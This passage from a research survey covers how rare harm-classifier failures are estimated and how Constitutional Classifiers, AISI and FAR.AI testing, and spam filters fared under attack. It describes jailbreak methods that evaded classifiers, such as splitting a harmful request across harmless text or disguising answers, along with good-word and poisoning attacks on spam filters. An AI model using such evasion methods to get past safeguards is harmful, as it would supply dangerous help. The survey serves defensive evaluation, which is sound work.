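If four rounds each keep a tenth of the inputs and 30% of the last population are failures, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. The method has reached rates this low with populations of 1,000, although the random alterations in step 3 require many extra evaluations. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), the two practical difficulties are estimating the fraction at each step efficiently and choosing good levels. The adaptive version addresses the second by setting the levels from the scores.

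Stefan Webb and colleagues applied multilevel splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They worked with image recognition, where a program can make an arbitrarily small change to a picture and measure how close the model is to a wrong answer. Text doesn't allow such small steps. With a harm classifier, people would also have to check the survivors at every level, in case a change that lowered the score had removed the harm. Ziegler and colleagues suggested trying something similar on injury classifiers but didn't do it themselves.

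Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid the need for human judgment by choosing failures that a program can measure: very long answers and endless repetition. Their method needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They use a second language model's vocabulary to turn a short list of random numbers into a prompt, so that a small change in the numbers makes a small change in the prompt. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

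Real users don't write prompts this way, though. Eshra and colleagues got substantially different estimates when they generated the prompts with a different model. They caution that the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often failures happen in deployment.

### Searching first and correcting afterwards

Importance sampling looks for failures where they are common and then corrects for having looked there. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that an input *x* turns up in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) the probability that the search produces it. The failure rate in ordinary use is

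the average over *x* drawn from *q* of [ *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*), if *x* is a failure, and 0 otherwise ].

For example, if a certain veiled threat makes up one in a million ordinary messages but one in 100 of the messages from the search, each time the classifier misses it in the search, that counts as one ten-thousandth of a miss.

The correction requires both probabilities. A language model can provide them for text it wrote, but nobody knows the probability that a human contractor would write a particular sentence. Redwood therefore couldn't estimate a failure rate from the failures its contractors found, no matter how many they found.

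Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this method where they could check the answers. They used three very small language models and eight artificial sources of text, such as random strings of Spanish words, in which each token was independent of the others. For each source, they chose 256 tokens whose probability of being the model's top prediction was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion samples, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

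Their importance sampling methods used the model's gradients to search for inputs that produce the chosen token. They also tried a method that doesn't search for failures. It takes the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, 65,536 real samples yield 4.3 billion artificial ones.

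Importance sampling was the most accurate method, recombination came second, and both beat ordinary sampling. But many of the raw estimates were exactly zero because the search had found no input that worked, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in real use, since they are what the methods are meant to estimate.

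Parulekar and Liu repeated the tests with a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero, and added a form of multilevel splitting that works on the activations. Recombination tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. The splitting method's estimates were centred closer to the true probabilities but varied more between tokens. It sometimes badly underestimated a probability because its simple statistical description of the activations didn't fit. When the scoring rule penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the splitting method scored better on two of the three models and tied on the third. When the rule penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination scored better. An operator worried about catastrophic failures might prefer the method that tends to overestimate, even though it is less accurate.

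A developer could retrain a model to lower its estimated failure rate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training and can't deal with failures that the search never finds. Wu and Hilton are interested in estimates based on activations because they don't require a search and so might help with those failures. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. This advantage is still theoretical, since the tested behaviours were single tokens and no one has used such an estimate to retrain a harm classifier.

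Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to whole answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request once and answer it on a later attempt. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the 313 harmful requests in their test. After 10,000 attempts at each request, the model had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

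To estimate such probabilities with fewer attempts, Angell and colleagues changed the model's activations to make it less safe, collected its answers and reweighted them by how likely the unchanged model was to give each one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An operator could use the same approach to estimate how often a harmful answer gets past a filter, by counting only the answers that the filter passes and an independent judge labels harmful. This requires access to the model's weights.

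A precise estimate for one request is also a poor guide to the risk from similar requests. Phi-4, another chatbot, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the researchers reworded the question without trying to trick the model, the probability rose to 19%.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model would behave over many more requests than they had tested. They started with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a given harmful output. Even when a test produces no harmful output, some requests have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones help predict what a larger set would include.

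Let *p* be a request's elicitation probability and define its score as *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* does. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that among the riskiest requests

ln(share of requests that score above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

should hold approximately, for some constants *a* and *b*. The researchers fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the line predicts about 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

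They tested this method on several Claude models, using requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows how far off the forecasts typically were.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
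| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 test requests) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |
| Share of requests above a set risk level (from 1,000 test requests) | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |

Some forecasts that were far off raise the average error in the first row, but 72% were within a factor of ten. The straight line also underestimated the riskiest request less often than the bell curve did (34% of the time versus 72%). Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing the key information, the forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

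The largest forecasts covered a few hundred to about a thousand times as many requests as the tests. A popular chatbot may receive a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they haven't checked it at that scale. They also assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt, so the method can't predict the effect of a new kind of attack.

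Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates, using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the risk in the remaining 70%. The prediction was close, but they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same question could end up in both groups. This made the task easier than forecasting for new users.

A harm classifier's scores might suit this kind of forecast well. Each injury that Redwood's classifiers caught also has a score, and some were presumably only just above the threshold. A line fitted to the lowest scores could estimate the miss rate using more than two data points. This would work only if the misses were extreme cases of the same difficulties that produce low scores elsewhere, because the other scores couldn't be used to predict misses with unrelated causes.

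The best check on any of these forecasts is to compare it with what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes taking conversations from earlier deployments, having a new model write the next reply, and auditing the results. Developers can then publish expected rates of misbehaviour before release and later compare them with what users encounter. The method addresses the artificial inputs used in most of the other studies, but it relies on counting failures directly and, as Eshra and colleagues point out, loses precision when failures are rare enough.

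## Expert attacks on the classifiers that guard deployed language models

Some AI companies use harm classifiers to stop their chatbots from helping people with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They pay experts to attack these classifiers, sometimes for thousands of hours. The attackers know roughly how the defence works and can win large prizes, so these tests resemble serious misuse more closely than most laboratory experiments. But the companies usually change several things between tests, which makes it hard to tell how much retraining the classifiers helped.

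### Training a classifier from written rules

The best-documented example is a system from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, that is meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all harmful requests on a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argued that people without scientific training would need reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon, so a trick that worked on only one question would help them little.

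The developers start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons, for example, permits discussion of the chemistry of cooking and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of each kind. Programs translate and paraphrase these texts and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. This should leave the meaning unchanged, so each new text keeps the original's label and nobody has to label the texts one by one.

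The researchers used these texts to train two classifiers. One screens the user's request. The other estimates, after every token of the chatbot's answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system stopped the answer too late in about 1.2% of cases, after the chatbot had given harmful information.

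Including texts written from the list of permitted content improved the classifiers' performance against jailbreaks by more than 40%, even though the training data already contained other harmless texts. The developers set the thresholds to limit false positives, so a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold for everything else. Dinan and colleagues and Qi and colleagues had also found that harmful examples need suitable harmless ones alongside them.

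### Two months of attacks on the prototype

Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for an attack that got the model to answer them all. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model typically gave.

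Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate is the source of the often-quoted figure of "more than 3,000 hours". The researchers based it on usage logs, which they calibrated against the hours the attackers reported, so it could be too high.

None of the 113 reported attacks got the chatbot to answer all ten questions, and nine got answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard that required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no attack got more than five answers, and the most successful person got six by combining several attacks. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that retraining could not have fixed. The error let the chatbot continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged its answer.

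The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot service. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, and blocking so much makes a classifier much harder to get past. The result shows that experts struggled to find a universal jailbreak when the operator gave little weight to false positives.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected on his weblog to the goal of a single universal jailbreak. He thought an attack that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues did count partial successes, but they argue that many scored higher than their usefulness warranted. Some attackers had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others had obtained very long answers that earned points by including a lot of material.

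The paper also uses a simple model to estimate how much partial success would help someone carry out a process with many steps. Suppose a person who gets a full answer completes a step 95% of the time, and a person who gets half the detail completes it 50% of the time. If the guarded chatbot gives full answers for 60% of steps and half answers for the rest, the average chance of completing a step is

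0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is about 8% with an unguarded model (0.95^50) and two in a million with the guarded one (0.77^50). This difference depends on assuming that the steps are independent and that the person gets one try at each. Someone who could ask follow-up questions after a failure would do much better. Sharma and colleagues present this mathematical model only as an illustration.

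### A usable version and a public challenge

For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, trained on more texts with more variations, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. This version covered only chemical weapons and reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers chose the thresholds partly based on results from their own collection of jailbreaks, so the 4.4% figure may be a little too low.

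The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which was too few to rule out chance. False positives were much more common on specialist subjects. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of users' chemistry questions, and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test written to challenge experts. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

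Anthropic then let the public attack a system of this kind from 3 to 10 February 2025. Its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that some 339 people spent around 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four attacks universal and another borderline universal. It paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

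The classifiers therefore withstood attacks for nearly a week before failing at the task they were built for. However, the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could study a fixed target. In ordinary use, the company could watch for accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and respond, perhaps by retraining on a few examples of the new attack, as Peng and colleagues had proposed.

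The prototype had survived more hours of attack, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The questions, graders and participants differed, and the prototype refused harmless requests far more often.

### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the older design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text, so that the first classifier missed it. The attacker could also get the chatbot to word its answer so that it looked innocent to the second classifier, which hadn't seen the request.

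These attacks also made the chatbot less capable, because it had to disguise its answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of GPQA's hardest set of questions correctly, but only 49% and 32% under two of the attacks. The large gap between those two figures worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers might find disguises that reduced accuracy even less.

They addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the request, then repeatedly rereads it together with the answer as the answer grows. Dinan and colleagues had faced the same problem on a small scale, when their classifier couldn't recognise an insult without the earlier conversation.

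The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two separate ones, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one examines everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger one for a decision. Because it doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. About 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which makes use of calculations the chatbot has already done. While producing each token *t*, the chatbot computes long lists of internal activations, written here as *a*(*t*). The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

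*z*(*t*) = *w* · *a*(*t*) + *b*.

A higher *z*(*t*) means the exchange looks more harmful. Calculating *z*(*t*) takes thousands of times less computation than running even a small separate model. In training, the researchers averaged *z* over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word wouldn't cause the classifier to flag the exchange.

They also had to handle labels that apply only to whole exchanges. Two answers may start with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards one half, because half of its examples are labelled "harmful". The researchers instead weighted each position in proportion to e^*z*, using the averaged *z*, so that training depends mostly on the positions the probe scores highest for harm and little on the harmless opening.

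When the probe is suspicious, a larger classifier reads the exchange as well, and the system combines their scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier).

The probe and the separate classifier together caught more attacks than either did alone. One reason seems to be that they make different mistakes, while two separate classifiers tend to miss the same attacks.

The table compares the four systems. A "high-risk find" is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives.

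| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

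Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computing relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. Relative to the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold.

They also compare the final system's refusal rate, 0.05% on real traffic in December 2025, with the 0.38% reported in the earlier paper. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement came before they introduced exchange classifiers or probes. The 0.38% figure also came from only 5,000 conversations.

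The evidence that the final system is harder to break is much weaker, because that system had only one find. A 95% interval for its rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 finds per 1,000 attempts, and the upper end is higher than the oldest system's rate. The three newer systems combined had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If all the systems were equally hard to break, a gap this large in favour of the newer ones would appear about one time in 20. This calculation treats every attempt as independent, but one person may make thousands of similar attempts.

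The time each find took doesn't settle the question either. The single find against the final system took 30 hours, and the researchers point out that the fastest find against every other system took less time. But a system with 13 finds is more likely to have a quick one among them. The four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to discover, while the only one against the exchange classifier took 100.

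### What it means that no attack answered all eight questions

Attackers in this reward programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. None submitted an attack that got at least half the detail of an unguarded model on all eight questions, but one person got answers to at least six.

A system as weak as the oldest one could have produced the same result by luck. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the oldest system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about one universal jailbreak on average, and none about a third of the time.

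The system with the small classifier in front had a more convincing record. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak against it in 569,000 attempts. If participants had found them at the same rate as for the oldest system, there would have been only about a 4% chance of finding none. Yet Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result therefore doesn't show how well the system resists more capable attackers with better tools. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

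The result also applies only to eight questions about weapons, and it doesn't show how the system would perform on other subjects or how many harmful answers it lets through in ordinary use. Because the grader gave credit for half the detail, it may have counted some answers that would be useless in a laboratory and rejected short ones containing the one fact an expert was missing.

### How much of the improvement came from retraining

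Both generations of these classifiers were trained mostly on texts that illustrate the written rules, not texts chosen because an earlier classifier had missed them, so neither is a straightforward case of adversarial training.

Missed cases did influence training, however. Sharma and colleagues say that when they noticed weaknesses during development, they adapted the classifiers without having to collect data by hand, and they advise others to update the rules in the same way. A developer who finds that the classifier misses one kind of request can add a rule about it and generate thousands of new examples. This is an indirect form of adversarial training, because the missed case determines the topic of the new data but may not be part of it. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by adding categories of harmless text that the previous classifier had wrongly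 blocked.

They had a language model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and found that training on these improved the prototype. They left such attacks out of the chemical weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to forbidden content for the labels to be reliable. Ilin and colleagues had a related problem when their generator wrote texts that didn't match their labels.

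Some attacks by people were probably used in training too. After the public challenge, Anthropic said it would apply what it had learned to later versions. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, all of them people "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training". This implies that other people's exchanges were used, but the researchers don't report how many or what difference they made. They list automated attacks as one way to improve the training data in future.

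The change from separate classifiers to the exchange classifier comes closest to testing architecture alone. The researchers did no special training for the exchange classifier. They took the kind of classifier that had screened requests and let it read the answers as well. Both systems used rules about the same kinds of weapons, and both had thresholds that refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The rate of high-risk finds fell by half. The chatbot behind the classifiers had also changed, and the counts are small, but there is a clear reason the new design should help, because it gave the classifier information that retraining could not have supplied.

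The next step came closer to testing retraining. For the two-stage system, the researchers trained new classifiers from newer language models, and the rate of finds stayed almost the same (0.0088 per 1,000 attempts against 0.0089). They also raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes. The attackers may have become more effective as the classifiers improved, so the similar rates don't prove that the new training was useless.

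To isolate the effect of retraining, a company would have to train two classifiers with the same design, rules and false positive rate, include the discovered misses in only one training set, and have new attackers try to fool both. Redwood did something like this with its injury classifiers and found that attacks took twice as long against the one trained on the misses. The comparisons between Anthropic's systems can't provide an equivalent figure.

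One reason Sharma and colleagues turned to classifiers was that retraining the chatbot itself had not worked reliably. In early experiments, they trained a model not to give the harmful answers that attackers had obtained, but this protection didn't consistently carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

### Attack times measured by a government institute

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since late 2023, and some of its researchers specialise in breaking safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says these researchers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested, and records how long this took.

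In the best-known comparison, AISI attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes and the second more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Xander Davies, who leads the team, gave further figures in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), first published in the *New York Times*, includes a more recent figure.

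| What AISI attacked | Expert time |
|---|---|
| First of two leading systems, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Second system, six months newer, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026, hacking advice | About 6 hours |

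The 40-fold increase is evidence that some systems have become much harder to attack, but it isn't the average rate of progress. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as "between model generations", but AISI compared two unnamed systems, which may not be successive versions of the same model or even come from the same company. The table shows differences almost as large between subjects for a single model.

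The two attacks also differed in that the first only required the expert to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new universal jailbreak. Until the company fixed the weakness, anyone who learned of that jailbreak could have repeated it in far less than seven hours. The times therefore measure how long it took to find a working attack. They would overstate the protection against people who copy published attacks and understate it against beginners working alone, who AISI expects would need much longer.

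AISI credits the progress to several new layers of defence, including better safety training, monitoring systems such as Constitutional Classifiers and faster repair of newly discovered jailbreaks. It found hardly any relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. A company's investment in safeguards mattered more, and companies have invested most heavily in biology. Retraining is part of that investment, but the attack times can't show how large a part.

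### Fixes, second attacks and independent testers

A second attack after a weakness has been fixed would show more directly what retraining achieves. AISI says that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and helped the companies fix them. It doesn't say how long a new attack took after the fixes, so even after many repairs, the next universal jailbreak might have taken the same few hours to find.

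The testers would need time to search for a new jailbreak, using the same tools and questions as before, rather than only replaying the reported one. The company would also have to report whether false positives had increased.

In AISI's test of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, expert attackers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also worked when the model carried out tasks over many steps. A fix for individual requests would have left the underlying weakness in place, because the same strategy got past the safeguards on all of them.

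Independent testers have generally had more success breaking these systems than participants in the developers' reward programmes. They found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's two-stage system when participants in its reward programme had found none, and AISI has not yet reported a system whose safeguards it couldn't break. This is probably partly because the testers are more skilled. Reward programmes also depend on volunteers choosing to spend time on a difficult task with an uncertain prize, while a professional team can keep going until it succeeds.

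These outside tests are only partly independent, however. AISI works with the companies whose models it tests, and it doesn't name the systems in its main comparison. OpenAI chose the requests for the GPT-5.5 test. Developers also have information that outsiders usually lack, especially the records of ordinary traffic needed to measure false positives. AISI reports attack times without refusal rates, so readers can't tell whether a system became harder to attack because its classifiers improved or because they blocked more requests of all kinds.

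FAR.AI, a research organisation that has also tested Anthropic's classifiers, measures attacker effort in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates what it would cost to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models for chemical, biological or hacking attacks. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. They did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs across the four models differed by more than a factor of 100. FAR.AI tested every model under identical conditions, which makes its comparison between companies fairer than one based on AISI's anonymous examples. But the $14,000 is only a lower limit for the attacks FAR.AI tried, and an attacker with a new idea might spend much less.

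## The record of spam filtering

Spammers with money at stake have been attacking spam filters for more than two decades. Filter operators don't have to hire anyone to look for missed cases, because spammers send new ones every day and recipients report them. Each report gives the operator a labelled example, for retraining, of harmful text that the filter passed.

### From hand-written rules to counting words

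At first, programmers wrote filtering rules by hand. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes spending about six months on them. A rule against the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and blocked only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. He thought most users would find missing a legitimate message about ten times worse than receiving spam.

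He got better results by letting a program count words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It gave each word a spam probability,

*p* = (*b* / *B*) / (*b* / *B* + 2*g* / *G*),

where *b* and *g* are the number of times the word occurs in the spam and in the legitimate mail, and *B* and *G* are the numbers of messages of each kind. Doubling *g* makes the filter slower to condemn a word. The program kept every *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, and assigned 0.4 to words it hadn't seen before.

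When a new message arrives, the program takes the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / [ *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ) ].

It blocks the message if *P* is above 0.9. Take the invented message "Free watches tonight", with these counts:

| Word | Times in 4,000 spam messages | Times in 4,000 legitimate messages | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
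| free | 1,200 | 100 | 0.86 |
| watches | 400 | 5 | 0.98 |
| tonight | 20 | 90 | 0.10 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.084, and the three values of 1 − *p* multiply to 0.0031. *P* is therefore 0.084 / 0.0871, or 0.96, and the filter blocks the message even though "tonight" is evidence that the message is legitimate.

Graham reported fewer than 5 misses per 1,000 spam messages and no false positives. He tested the filter on his own mail, though, which was unusually easy to tell from spam. For example, he wrote a lot about the programming language Lisp, which spammers didn't write about. One spam message that got through happened to mention several programming languages and the name of one of his friends.

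### Labels from the people who receive the mail

Graham wanted every mail program to have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Whenever a user deleted a missed message as spam, the filter would treat the words in it as stronger evidence of spam. Each user would train a separate filter, so a spammer whose message got past one couldn't be sure it would get past another.

Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* informally records how quickly such a filter learned. It was 95% accurate within a day, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months, so its error rate fell by almost four-fifths with no work beyond sorting the mail.

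Large providers can pool many users' reports. Hotmail, for instance, asked volunteers to label some of the messages they received. These labels aren't very reliable, because people click the wrong button or disagree about what spam is. Better models don't remove the disagreement. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) found that two large language models were good at recognising phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or money) but had trouble with the subjective distinction between spam and wanted mail.

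The big advantage of user reports over a hired red team's findings is that they involve real spammers' messages, so the operator doesn't have to guess which tricks spammers will use. However, the reports arrive only after a message has reached someone, and they leave out every miss that nobody noticed or bothered to report.

### Disguised spellings and added words

Spammers were already writing "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe" to evade hand-written rules before Graham's article appeared, according to MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003). The same trick works only briefly against a word-counting filter. "Free w4tches tonight" scores only 0.31 at first, because the filter has never seen "w4tches". Once a few users have reported such messages, the disguised word has a spam probability of 0.99 and the message scores 0.985, more than the undisguised version did. Graham had predicted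 this, since a legitimate sender has no reason to disguise a word.

Adding harmless words is harder to counter. If "apparently" has a probability of 0.10, "Free watches tonight, apparently" scores 0.75 and gets through. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past two filters trained on Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other used logistic regression, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table shows the results.

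| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Best list made without testing the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
| First words that work in test messages | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Strongest words found in test messages | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had been adding them for some time. The lists in the first row contain words common in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam.

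Logistic regression missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but it was easier to fool because it relied heavily on a few words. A spammer who found nine of these words and added them to messages could get half of the blocked spam through. Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, which forced the spammer to add 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

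They then retrained the filters on the attacks. They disguised the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, added those messages to the training data with extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on a second set of 5,000.

| Filter and attack | Fall in blocked spam before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, first words found | 62.5% | None |
| Naive Bayes, strongest words | 87.2% | None |
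| Logistic regression, first words found | 99.8% | None |
| Logistic regression, strongest words | 99.9% | 0.15% |

One round of retraining almost completely undid the damage. But the second set apparently used the same word lists as the first, so the retrained filter was tested on a repeat of the same attack. Lowd and Meek don't report how many words a spammer would need after building a new list against the retrained filter, so the experiment doesn't show that the next attack became harder.

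A spammer's word list works only for a limited time. Suppose spammers use "apparently" until it appears 180 times in 4,000 spam messages. Once the filter is retrained, the word's spam probability rises to 0.5, so it no longer affects the score, and "Free watches tonight, apparently" scores 0.96 again. The spammer then has to find another word, perhaps by sending thousands more test messages. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that operators could retrain filters faster than spammers could replace their lists.

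### Pictures and new senders

In the mid-2000s, many spammers began putting their sales pitch in an image, where word-counting filters couldn't detect it. Retraining the filters on more of these messages couldn't make the words in the images detectable, so developers added software that recognises text in images. Spammers responded with speckled backgrounds and distorted letters.

A message with a picture still contains some text that the filter can use. Graham's program also read the hidden parts of each email, including the headers, which record the servers a message passed through. In one spam message he analysed, the fifteen most informative words included "jpg", a common image format, with a spam probability of 0.99. This example predates widespread image spam and doesn't show how well his filter would have worked against it.

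Graham expected spammers to keep changing their servers and sending software, because otherwise the headers would identify them even if they reworded the text. He guessed that this would be harder than disguising the message, but he didn't measure it. A filter that learns to flag mail from one server is of little use once the spammer moves to another, so providers increasingly required senders to prove who they were.

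### Spam written for the training data

Retraining on attackers' messages lets the attackers choose part of the training data. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an early experiment in which poisoning made the filter block more legitimate mail as spam. The experimenters suggested ignoring common words, which an attacker can easily guess.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that such an attack needs little access. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads that works much like Graham's. The attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Users or administrators correctly label these emails as spam, and after the next retraining the filter treats every one of those words as stronger evidence of spam.

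In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails, or 1% of the total, were enough to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers expected most users to stop using the filter at that error rate, which would benefit the spammer. The attack is more conspicuous than the 1% suggests because the emails are very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the real mail combined.

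A more selective attack could block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing names and phrases that the bid will probably include. In tests on 20 target emails, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets.

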